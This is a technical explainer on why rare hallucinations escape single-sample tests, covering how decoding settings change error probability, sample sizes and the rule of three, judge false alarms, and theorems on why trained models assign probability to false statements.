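# Rare hallucinations that standard decoding tests miss

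## How language models choose words, and what a rare output is

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a language model that is false or that the source text given to the model does not support. Some hallucinations appear nearly every time someone asks the question. Rare ones appear once in a hundred tries, or once in ten thousand, and the model otherwise answers correctly. Most tests of factual accuracy take one answer per question, using one fixed rule for choosing words from the model's probabilities. Such a test will usually miss a rare false answer, and under some rules that answer can never appear.

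### From probabilities to text

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and each one comes from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands, according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI systems. At each step the model computes a raw score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text so far. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that every probability is positive and they add up to one. A decoder then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes new scores.

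The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the context of the tokens before it:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

If the decoder samples each token in proportion to its probability, the chance of producing a given answer is exactly the product of its tokens' probabilities. Adding up these products for every false answer would give the total chance of a false answer, but there are too many possible answers to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of only 20 tokens, by Hydari and Iqbal's count.

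In an invented example, a user asks what year two countries signed a treaty. The model has written "They signed it in", and the next token is the year. (Real systems may split a year into several tokens, but this example treats it as one.) The right year has a probability of 0.93, and three wrong years have probabilities of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. For simplicity, every other token has a probability of zero.

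The per-prompt error probability is the chance that one sampled answer to a fixed prompt, under a fixed decoding setting, is a hallucination. A decoding setting is the rule and parameters the decoder uses to choose tokens. In the treaty case, only the year can be wrong, so the error probability is the chance that the decoder picks any of the three wrong years.

### Decoding settings

Full sampling at temperature 1 uses the model's probabilities unchanged, so the error probability is 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.07, or 7%.

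Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, which here is the right year, so the error probability is 0. Someone who asked the question 10,000 times would get the right year every time and see no sign of the other 7%.

Temperature is a number T that divides the scores before the softmax. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its new probability is

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Since exp(z/T) equals exp(z) raised to the power 1/T, there is a shortcut that needs no scores: raise each original probability to the power 1/T, then divide by the new total. At temperature 0.5 the power is 2. Squaring the four probabilities gives 0.8649, 0.0016, 0.0004 and 0.0001, which add up to 0.8670. The wrong years hold 0.0021 of that, and 0.0021 / 0.8670 is about 0.24%, or one answer in roughly 410. A temperature above 1 works the other way. At T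 = 2 the power is one half, and the same steps with square roots give an error probability of about 31%.

As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it divides by T, so software that accepts T = 0 usually switches to greedy or nearly greedy decoding.

Low temperature makes unlikely tokens less likely, but every token keeps a positive probability, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. Truncation removes some tokens entirely. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. With k = 2 in the treaty question, the tokens with probabilities 0.93 and 0.04 remain, so the error probability is 0.04 / 0.97, or about 4.1%. A fixed k fits some contexts badly because the number of reasonable next words can range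 from one to dozens.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed top-p sampling as a remedy. This method lets the number of tokens vary. It keeps the smallet set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales as before. At p = 0.9, it keeps only the right year, since 0.93 exceeds 0.9, and the error probability is 0. With the same model at p = 0.95, the decoder also has to keep the wrong year, which has probability 0.04. This brings the total to 0.97, and the error probability rises to 0.04 / 0.97, again about 4.1%.

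Developers often combine temperature with truncation. Temperature is normally applied first, so a high temperature can undo the protection truncation seems to offer. At T = 2, the right year's probability drops to about 0.69, so top-p at 0.9 keeps three tokens and the error probability rises from 0 to about 26%.

| Decoding setting | Years the decoder can pick | Error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 |
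| Top-p 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 4 | 0.24% |
| Top-p 0.95 | 2 | 4.1% |
| Full sampling, temperature 1 | 4 | 7% |
| Temperature 2, then top-p 0.9 | 3 | 26% |
| Temperature 2 | 4 | 31% |

Any statement about how often a model hallucinates holds for only one decoding setting. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a method for computing bounds on a model's output probabilities and specifies that these bounds hold only if the decoding strategy stays the same throughout.

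Longer sampled answers are more likely to contain an error. Suppose an answer contains ten facts like the year, each with a 0.93 chance of coming out right when the earlier ones are right. Full sampling gets all ten right with probability 0.93¹⁰, about 48%, while greedy decoding always gets them right.

The zeros in the table are calculated values, and commercial services do not always match them in practice. For *Place Matters* (2025), researchers put legal questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in late 2024 with the temperature at 0, and still got varying answers to identical queries, so they asked each question ten times and graded the most frequent answer. Hydari and Iqbal list likely causes of such variation: the other requests a server processes in the same batch, low-level numerical routines, and changes of model version. Small numerical differences matter most when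 two tokens are nearly tied, and are unlikely to overturn a lead of 0.93 to 0.04.

### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers do not agree on what makes an answer a hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Kim and colleagues argue that only a wrong answer given without any expression of doubt should count. If a model is asked for the year of an 1849 treaty, neither "I don't know" nor "I am not sure, but maybe 1848" would count. It is easy to accept leaving out "I don't know", which makes no false statement about the treaty, but harder to accept leaving out the hedged guess. A judge (the person or model that decides whether an answer counts) who includes such guesses will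 report a higher error rate than one who doesn't.

Definitions of hallucination also differ in what they compare the output with. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) separates factuality errors from faithfulness errors. A factuality error conflicts with real-world facts or can't be verified, such as crediting Thomas Edison with the telephone. A faithfulness error departs from the user's input or contradicts the rest of the answer, such as a summary that places the origin of the Nile in the mountain ranges of central Africa when the supplied passage places it in the Great Lakes region.

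An answer can pass one of these tests and fail the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the text. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes that content that goes beyond the source can also be accurate. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) accepts either standard, as does the definition at the start of this section.

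The choice of reference can change the error probability a great deal. Suppose the prompt in the treaty case includes a document that misprints the year, the misprinted year is the one with probability 0.04, and the model's probabilities stay the same. Under full sampling, the error probability is 7% when answers are checked against the historical record and 96% when they are checked against the document.

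### Persistent and occasional errors

The treaty question produces an occasional error, a hallucination that appears in a minority of samples while the usual answer is right. A persistent error appears in most samples of the same prompt. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) sampled 30 answers at temperature 1 to each question in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model Mistral-7b-Instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the correct answer, once. A test that takes a single answer will almost certainly catch a persistent error like this one. It will often miss errors in the paper's opposite category, "mostly correct with occasional errors".

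Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They study wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning they change with the random seed, and separate them from answers that are consistently wrong because the training data contained a misconception. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D, under identical instructions.

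"Confabulation" has two nearly opposite meanings in this literature. Farquhar and colleagues use it for arbitrary errors that come and go, while Kim and colleagues use it for an error that survives every rewording, instruction and decoding setting they try. Kim and colleagues call an error that some variation corrects a "semantic illusion".

Neither of Kim and colleagues' labels fits the treaty question. Their procedure first checks the model's answer to the original prompt and, if it is correct, counts the question as free of hallucination. They used five decoding settings: greedy decoding, and temperatures of 0.2 and 0.7, each with top-p at 0.80 and 0.95. For the treaty prompt as worded, all five give an error probability of exactly 0. Even at temperature 0.7, the probability of the right year rises to about 0.98, so a top-p of 0.95 excludes everything else. The scheme works well for sorting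 questions that a model gets wrong, but it mostly doesn't cover occasional errors on questions that the model usually gets right.

A model can reliably get a question wrong without giving the same wrong answer each time. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) asked four models trivia-style questions three times each and looked at the questions where all three answers were wrong. At least two of the answers matched on 16% to 77% of these questions, depending on the model and the question set. For example, a model asked what sport Masahito Noto plays answered "baseball" all three times; the answer is football. On the remaining questions, all three wrong answers were different. Three samples are few, since a model that gets a question wrong half the time will miss it three times in a row one time in eight, but the range is wide enough to show that persistent errors can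 vary.

Greedy decoding can give a different answer from most samples, because it takes the most probable token at each step and never compares whole answers. Suppose the model can open its reply with "In" (probability 0.40), "They" (0.35) or "The" (0.25). After "In" it gives a wrong year with probability 0.9, and after either of the others it gives the right year with probability 0.95. Greedy decoding opens with "In" and gets the year wrong every time, while full sampling gets it right with probability 0.40 × 0.1 + 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.61.

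*LLMs Know More Than They Show* reports cases where greedy decoding gave a wrong answer to a question the model often answered correctly when sampled. On TriviaQA questions where at least half of the 30 samples, but not all, were right, greedy decoding was wrong about 12% of the time for Mistral-7b-Instruct and 7% for Llama-8b-Instruct, but only 2% for the versions of these models without instruction training. On arithmetic problems that met the same condition, Llama-8b without instruction training was right 77% of the time with greedy decoding and 88% with one of the 30 samples picked at random. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and the rates for current ones may well differ, but the mechanism is inherent to greedy decoding. Besides missing occasional errors, a greedy test can report an error that most users of a sampling system would never see.

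### Rare answers and rare prompts

A wrong answer can be rare because the model seldom gives it to a particular prompt, or because the prompt itself is rare. In the second case, a model may answer almost every question correctly but fail, perhaps every time, on one that few people ask. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) describe these as two axes of safety evaluation, the distribution of inputs and the distribution of outputs for a single query. They argue that most existing work searches over inputs and draws only one or a few outputs per query.

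Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give the output side a formal definition. Fix a prompt x. Let Φ(y) equal 1 if the answer y has the property of interest and 0 if it does not. The probability of the event is then the average of Φ(y) over answers drawn from the model:

μ(x) = Σ P(y | x) Φ(y), summed over all answers y

When the property is "the judge counts this answer as a hallucination", μ(x) is the per-prompt error probability, which is 0.07 for the treaty question under full sampling. The error rate for a population of users is the average of μ(x) over the prompts they send. Strict greedy decoding always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so μ(x) is either 0 or 1, and hallucinations are rare only if users rarely send the prompts that produce them.

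From here on, a rare hallucination means a rare answer to a fixed prompt. Research on rare prompts complements research on rare answers. Yang and colleagues call their own work a complement to the search for harmful prompts, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which builds on methods for rare inputs, uses the same word for work on repeated sampling of one query.

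An ordinary accuracy score does not distinguish a model with a small chance of error on every question from one that always fails on a few. Suppose two models each answer 10,000 questions once. The first has a 1% chance of error on every question, while the second is always wrong on 100 of them and always right on the rest. Both should get about 100 wrong, so their scores will look alike. On a second run, the second model fails on the same 100 questions, which its developers can list and try to fix. The first model fails on a mostly new set, and every question it got right the first time still carries a 1% risk of error.

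## How many rare errors a test can miss

Suppose a model answers a certain prompt falsely with probability p. One sampled answer is then free of error with probability 1 − p. If the samples are independent, meaning that no answer changes the chance of error in another, these probabilities multiply:

P(no error in n samples) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If an error occurs with probability p in each sample, the chance that n independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)^n. For small p, this is very close to e^(−np), where np is the expected number of errors. With p = 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 samples has an expected count of 0.1 and misses the error about 90% of the time. A test of 10,000 samples has an expected count of 1 and still misses the error about 37% of the time.

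| Samples | Chance of seeing no error, p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 37% |
| 30,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 5% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, the tester needs n samples, where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Solving for n gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p. For p = 10⁻⁴, the tester needs 29,956 samples.

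Measuring p takes far more samples than seeing one error. The standard error of an observed error rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) use this formula to show that estimating p = 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 10⁻⁶ takes about ten million samples. At p = 10⁻⁴, the same relative precision takes a million. Importance sampling can greatly reduce these numbers. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) faced the same sampling problem in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, though they measured readability rather than truth. They drew 4.2 million completions of one prompt from a small story-writing model at temperature 1, looking for text that was unusually hard to read, and many of the most extreme score ranges still had no samples.

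### What a clean test rules out

In practice a tester knows n, has seen no errors, and wants to know how large p could still be. The usual approach is to rule out any p that would have made a clean result unlikely, with 5% as the cutoff. The largest p that survives satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because ln 0.05 is about −3. This is a 95% upper bound: if many testers followed the procedure, at most 5% of them would report a bound below the true p. It does not mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of being under the bound, which would also depend on what the tester believed beforehand.

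The statistician Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to use it. They examined published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a major vascular injury. These results were still compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 in one study and 12 in 100 in another.

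If a language model answers a prompt 1,000 times without an error, the 95% confidence upper bound on its error probability for that prompt is 0.3%, which is 30 times 10⁻⁴. After 30 answers without an error, the bound is about 10%. The 3/n approximation is inaccurate for a single answer, and the exact formula gives a bound of 95%. So if a benchmark samples one answer to a question and it is correct, the result rules out only error probabilities above 95% for that question.

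Higher confidence raises the numerator, to about 4.6 for a 99% upper bound. When Kim, Gu and colleagues found no failures in a million trials, they reported an upper limit of 5.3 in a million. Their limit is higher because their 99% interval is two-sided, which allows only a 0.5% chance of error on the upper side.

### From a probability to errors per day

The expected number of errors per day is the average error probability times the daily number of answers. Users sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary published by the United Nations University. The number is probably higher now, since weekly users have grown from about 700 million to 1.2 billion. The 1.2 billion figure is from November 2026 and comes from an OpenAI executive, as reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI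 ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

With 2.5 billion answers a day, an average error probability of 10⁻⁴ would produce about 250,000 false answers a day. This figure is only illustrative, because many messages ask for help with writing and have no fact to get wrong. If 10,000 people a day ask the same question, and each answer has probability p = 10⁻⁴ of being false, an average of one person a day gets a false answer. The chance that at least one person does on a given day is 63%.

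If the tested prompts are a random sample of what users send, the rule of three gives an upper limit on daily errors when a test finds none. At the same volume, the limit is 250,000 errors a day after 30,000 error-free answers and 7,500 after a million. Lowering the limit to one error a day would take 7.5 billion error-free answers, or three full days of the service's traffic. Research tests are much smaller. Dorman and colleagues generated on the order of a billion tokens for each of their experiments, which would take a few seconds at the rate Google reports for Gemini, about 10¹⁵ tokens a month.

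An upper bound is a poor forecast, though. The 30,000 error-free answers are also compatible with an error rate of zero, so someone who hires staff to handle 250,000 complaints a day may be wasting money. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious 95% bounds can cause this kind of problem when people use them in later calculations. It recommends stating prior information openly and carrying the full range of uncertainty into those calculations.

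### Why a bound holds for one decoding setting

None of this helps someone who tests with greedy decoding but deploys with sampling, because every greedy run gives the same answer. In the treaty example, 30,000 error-free greedy answers would give an upper bound of 10⁻⁴ on the error rate, which is correct for greedy decoding but far below the 7% error probability under full sampling.

The error rate could be much higher than 7%. A correct greedy answer shows only that no other single token had a higher probability. With four candidate years, the correct one might have a probability of 0.26 and the other three a combined 0.74, and the model would look just as reliable under greedy decoding. The small variations in commercial services' output at temperature 0 don't solve this problem, because they don't occur in proportion to the model's probabilities.

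Top-p sampling at 0.9 produces varied answers, and 30,000 without an error give an upper bound of 10⁻⁴ on the error probability at that setting. But the decoder may have discarded up to 10% of the probability at each step. For an answer that depends on one token, the error probability under full sampling could therefore be as high as 10⁻⁴ + 0.1, or about 10%, which is above the treaty question's 7%. The possible gap grows with length. Over 20 tokens, the chance that full sampling picks only tokens that top-p would have kept can be as low as 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so up to 88% of fully sampled answers could be ones the test could not have produced. Many of them may be harmless rewordings, but a top-p test cannot show how many are errors.

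A bound measured with full sampling carries over to top-p sampling better than the reverse. Top-p at 0.9 multiplies the probability of each token it keeps by at most 1/0.9. At the same temperature, an error is therefore at most 1/0.9 times as likely as under full sampling for a single token, and at most about 8 times as likely for 20 tokens. A tester covering both settings should therefore use full sampling. Greedy decoding needs a separate check, which takes only one run.

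### The same average with different risks

So far p has been the error probability of a single prompt. A test set has many prompts, and sets with the same average error probability can have very different risks. For example, two sets of 1,000 prompts could both average 10⁻⁴. In the first, every prompt has an error probability of 10⁻⁴. In the second, one prompt has an error probability of 0.1 and the other 999 have 0.

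| Samples per prompt | Risk spread evenly | Risk in one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% chance of at least one error | 10% chance of at least one error |
| 10 | 63% | 65% |
| 100 | about 10 errors, on about 10 prompts | about 10 errors, all on one prompt |

With one sample per prompt, the two sets look almost identical, and about nine runs in ten of either one give a perfect score. A perfect score does support a bound on the average error probability. The chance of a perfect score is the product of (1 − pᵢ) over the prompts, and for a given average this product is largest when every pᵢ is equal. The rule of three assumes they are equal, so its bound of 0.3% still holds for the average of the tested prompts when the risk is uneven. The bound doesn't apply to each prompt separately, and one prompt in the second set has an error probability of 10%.

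Repeated sampling quickly separates the two cases once errors appear. In the evenly spread set, two errors land on the same prompt about one time in a thousand, so a prompt that produces two errors is strong evidence that the risk is concentrated. But taking 100 samples per prompt means generating 100,000 answers. Testing broadly first and then resampling any prompt that produced an error takes fewer answers, though in the second set the first pass finds no errors to follow up nine times out of ten. Putting all 1,000 samples into one randomly chosen prompt is worse, because it will be the wrong prompt 99.9% of the time.

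People who send the bad prompt get a false answer one time in ten, far more often than the test-set average of 10⁻⁴. If that prompt makes up 1% of real traffic, the average over users is 10⁻³, ten times the test-set average.

Some real failures are concentrated on a single input value. Kim, Gu and colleagues built roughly 100,000 variants of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. In three examples, each from a different small model, a single value accounted for 81% to 86% of failures. Most of gpt-oss-20b-low's failures on a juggling problem, for example, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

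These were mathematical mistakes rather than false facts, and the method favours persistent errors because a variant counted as a failure only if a majority vote over several answers (often 16 or 24) was wrong or tied. If a prompt has a 10% chance of error on each answer, the chance that at least 8 of 16 answers are wrong is about 6 in 100,000, so voting would almost always hide an error that one user in ten would see. The paper notes that it is harder to concentrate on failures without voting. Its result is therefore good evidence that persistent errors cluster, but weak evidence about occasional errors.

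### False alarms from judges

All the calculations above assume that someone can tell a false answer from a good one. Reading a million answers by hand is impractical, so testers often use another model as the judge. Suppose the true error rate is 10⁻⁴ and the judge catches every error but wrongly flags 1% of good answers. In a million answers, it flags all 100 errors and 9,999 of the 999,900 good answers. About 99% of the flags are false alarms, and the flagged rate of about 1% is a hundred times the true error rate.

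Kucharski's *Small hallucinations, big problems* applies the same arithmetic to a model that scans news reports for an unusual event. If the event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in a day's reports and the model is wrong 1% of the time, false alerts are about ten times as common as real ones, so ten out of eleven alerts are false.

Judges also miss errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking how thorough the detection methods were before treating a count of zero as evidence of safety, and the same applies to judges. If a judge catches a fraction s of errors and flags none in n answers, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/(sn). A judge that catches half the errors therefore gives twice the bound of one that catches them all.

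To remove the false alarms, a person could check all 10,099 flags, which would take about 340 hours at two minutes each. A second automated judge with the same 1% false-alarm rate would cut the 9,999 false alarms to about 100, so about half the remaining flags would be real errors, provided the two judges make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same outdated reference, they will reject the same correct answers. Reviewing flags also can't recover errors that the first judge missed. If each judge independently catches 80% of errors, both will flag only 64 of the 100.

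Another remedy is to measure the judge's mistakes and correct for them. If the judge flags a fraction a of good answers and a fraction s of bad ones, the overall flag rate is f = sp + a(1 − p), and therefore

p = (f − a) / (s − a)

This recovers p exactly if a and s are known exactly, but for rare errors a has to be known very precisely. If a tester estimates the 1% false-alarm rate from 10,000 good answers checked by hand, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points, which is ten times p. Reducing it to a tenth of p would take about 99 million checked answers. I would not trust a corrected rate of 10⁻⁴ from a judge like this, and checking every flag takes far less work than measuring a that precisely.

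Random audits combine the two ideas. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents until they could bound the chance of a new kind of failure at 10%. With perfect labels, this took an average of 3,045 sessions, all labelled. When they used a cheap judge on every session and corrected it with random audits, they needed only 896 trusted labels but 8,943 sessions. A second method, which requested a trusted label whenever the judge's verdict was uncertain, needed more trusted labels (3,297) and more sessions than the perfect-label baseline.

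A 10% threshold is a thousand times higher than a rate of 10⁻⁴, and errors are much harder to find by auditing at the lower rate. Suppose the judge in the million-answer example misses half of the 100 errors. The other 50 are among roughly 990,000 unflagged answers, and an audit of 1,000 of those has a 5% chance of finding even one.

### Where independence fails

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ holds only if the samples are independent and have the same p. Separate samples from an unchanged model in fresh sessions roughly meet these conditions. In a continuing conversation, the samples are not independent, because a false year in the first reply becomes part of the prompt for the second. For this reason, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues restrict the method in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) to fresh sessions, and exclude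 agents whose tasks depend on one another through memory or tool use. A model update may change p, so error-free answers from the old version give no bound on p for the new one.

Reusing stored answers also breaks independence. To save computation, Kim, Gu and colleagues generated 16 to 40 answers per input and then drew repeatedly from that pool. An error that isn't in the pool can't appear even in a million draws, so their limit of 5.3 in a million strictly applies only to the stored answers and may be too low for the model.

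Testers can also invalidate a bound by choosing which results to count. They can safely check the tally early if they count from the first sample and claim a clean run only while there have been no errors, but the bound no longer holds if they restart the count after each error. If p = 10⁻⁴, a batch of 30,000 samples has about a 5% chance of containing no errors, so a tester who runs ten batches has a 40% chance of getting at least one clean batch to report. Developers have good reason to continue after a failure because they want to fix it and look for others. Li and colleagues' method allows this by bounding the chance of a failure unlike any seen so far, and its guarantee holds whenever the developer stops.

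Sampling a few prompts many times measures the error rate only on those prompts. Suppose 5% of the prompts that users send carry some risk of a false answer. Ten prompts drawn at random will include none of the risky ones 60% of the time, and then even a million samples of each would contain no false answers. The rule of three would give a very low upper bound on the error rate for those ten prompts but no bound for other prompts, so extrapolating to unseen prompts requires further assumptions.

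## Why trained models give false statements some probability

Models keep some probability on almost everything, including false answers, because the loss that developers minimise in training grows without limit as the probability a model gives to the token that actually appears approaches zero. This leaves rare hallucinations possible after training.

### The penalty for ruling a token out

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. The loss at each position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 4.6 at p = 0.01, 13.8 at p = 0.000001, and infinite at p = 0.

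Hedging is cheap by comparison. Lowering the usual token from 0.94 to 0.93 to make room for others adds about 0.011 to the loss each time the usual token appears. If an unusual token turns up a fraction q of the time, the average loss is lowest when its probability is exactly q. Zero is therefore the best value only for tokens that never occur in that context, and a finite body of text can't show which ones those are. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe the result as a mixture:

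P(model) = λ × P(true) + (1 − λ) × Q

Here P(true) is the distribution of real text, λ is close to 1, and Q is a nearly uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary. In this idealised picture, Q adds a little probability to every token, even those that would be absurd as the next word.

### The unreliable tail

Suppose Q's share is 1% and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. A given absurd token then has a probability of about 2 in 10 million, but over 200 tokens, full sampling has an 87% chance of drawing from Q at least once. Holtzman and colleagues use the term "unreliable tail" for the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens that together hold more probability than they should.

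Their evidence comes from GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, which they used to continue passages of web text. Under full sampling, the model assigned its output a lower probability than human writing, and the text tended to become incoherent. Sampling one bad word can also make the words after it worse. Hewitt and colleagues show this with a much simpler model that predicts each word from the previous four. Once it samples a word that never followed those four in training, it has no useful counts for predicting the next word, and the text turns into nonsense.

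Both papers are about coherence, which is a different problem from plausible false statements. Even if Q's share were 20%, it would give each token a probability of only about 4 in a million. The wrong treaty year, at 4%, is ten thousand times more likely. The smoothing model can account for gibberish and perhaps for some extremely rare falsehoods, but not for a wrong year at 4%.

### When cutting the tail removes errors

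Top-p and similar methods remove unlikely tokens. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under one condition, a suitable probability threshold removes every token whose true probability is zero. The condition is that the model gives every token at least e^(−δ) times its true probability. The model's probabilities can then fall below the true ones by a total of at most 1 − e^(−δ). Because both sets of probabilities add up to one, the model's can exceed the true ones by no more than the same total. A token whose true probability is zero can therefore get at most 1 − e^(−δ), so removing all tokens at or below that level removes every such token.

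If the model always gives at least 95% of the true probability, the threshold is 0.05. In the treaty example, that would remove all three wrong years. If the guarantee is only 50%, the threshold rises to 0.5, and the decoder can keep at most one token. In practice nobody knows δ, because measuring it would require the true distribution. The paper also gives a bound that depends only on the model's lowest probability, but if that probability is 2 in 10 million, the threshold is almost 1.

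Any threshold also risks removing good continuations. Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after a document opens with "Donald", so top-p at 0.95 excludes every other surname. This is worse when the model's most probable answer is wrong. In the World Heritage example, Mistral-7b-Instruct gave the right town once in 30 samples, so a 5% cutoff would probably have left only the wrong one.

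Finlayson and colleagues trace some of these misrankings to the "softmax bottleneck". A model computes its scores for tens of thousands of tokens from a much shorter list of internal numbers, so it can't set every token's probability independently. Their experimental decoder uses this structure to keep some unlikely tokens while dropping likelier ones. In pilot tests, it did better than threshold methods at settings close to greedy decoding. However, "true" here means true to the distribution of internet text, which gives popular misconceptions a positive probability, so even a perfect cut would keep them.

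### Facts missing from the training text

A model can also produce falsehoods after training on text that contains none. The preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues this by linking text generation to the apparently easier task of telling valid text from errors. The argument later appeared in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

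Suppose all plausible texts fall into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and the training text is entirely valid. We can then build a classification test in which half of the items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution and half are errors drawn uniformly from E. We can use any language model as the classifier by labeling a text "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and "error" otherwise.

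Each kind of labelling mistake implies errors in generation:

- **An error labelled valid.** Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates this one with a probability above 1/|E|. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the misclassification rate.
- **A valid text labelled an error.** The model gives each such text at most 1/|E|, so together they get at most |V|/|E|. If the model puts the right total probability on texts below the threshold, whatever the valid ones don't receive must go to errors.

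Adding the two cases gives the theorem:

generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

This δ is unrelated to Finlayson's. It measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives them. Pretraining should make δ small, because if the model gave these texts too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would reduce the loss.

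Suppose a model answers questions about the birthdays of 100 people, each equally likely to come up. It has learned 80 of the dates perfectly. The other 20 never appeared in training, so for those people it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The threshold is 1/364, since each person has 364 wrong dates. The model labels everything correctly for the first 80 people. For the other 20, every date's probability is just below the threshold, so the model mislabels the right date. It therefore mislabels 20% of the valid half of the test, or 10% of the whole test. Since δ is zero, the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 10% − 1/364, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

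Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how much is missing from real training text, based on the facts that appear in it exactly once. Suppose a text mentions birthdays ten times: four times for one person, twice each for two others, and once each for two more. Two of the ten mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, which suggests about a 20% chance that the next birthday mentioned will be one the text never gave. A model may well memorise a birthday that appears once, but it can't learn a missing one from the text.

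For arbitrary facts of this kind, with N training examples, a second theorem holds with 99% probability:

error rate ≥ share of one-offs − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 20% one-offs and δ = 0, the minimum for birthdays is about 7.7% after a million examples and 18.9% after a billion. The theorem assumes that:

- the answers follow no pattern and are independent of one another;
- each fact has a single wording;
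- users' prompts come from the same distribution as the training examples;
- the training text has no errors.

Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher still when the last three assumptions fail.

The result fits the fact that models rarely get country capitals wrong, since training text repeats nearly all of them. It fits invented references less well, since most publications appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models represent this kind of information poorly.

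### An average, not a risk for each prompt

Both theorems bound an average over prompts. In the birthday example, the average is about 20% because the error probability is zero for 80 people and 99.7% for the other 20, so all the errors are persistent. In a real case from the preprint, DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Kalai's own birthday and told to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

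A second hypothetical model gives the right date with a probability of 0.8 for all 100 people and spreads the other 0.2 evenly over the wrong dates. Its average error rate is also 20%, but all its errors are occasional. It passes the classification test perfectly, because each wrong date has a probability of only 0.2/364. Its δ is 0.2, so the theorem's lower bound on its error rate is negative and has no effect. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a model must occasionally get known facts wrong. It is also too coarse for very rare errors, since the 1/364 term alone is 27 times an error rate of 10⁻⁴.

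A model can still make occasional errors about facts it doesn't know, even if it usually declines to answer. Suppose that in the training text, 99% of the answers to questions about obscure birthdays are "I don't know" and 1% give the right date. A model that copied these proportions without knowing the date would make one up in about 1% of its answers. The same mechanism could produce an error once in 10,000 answers, though the theorem isn't enough to prove this.

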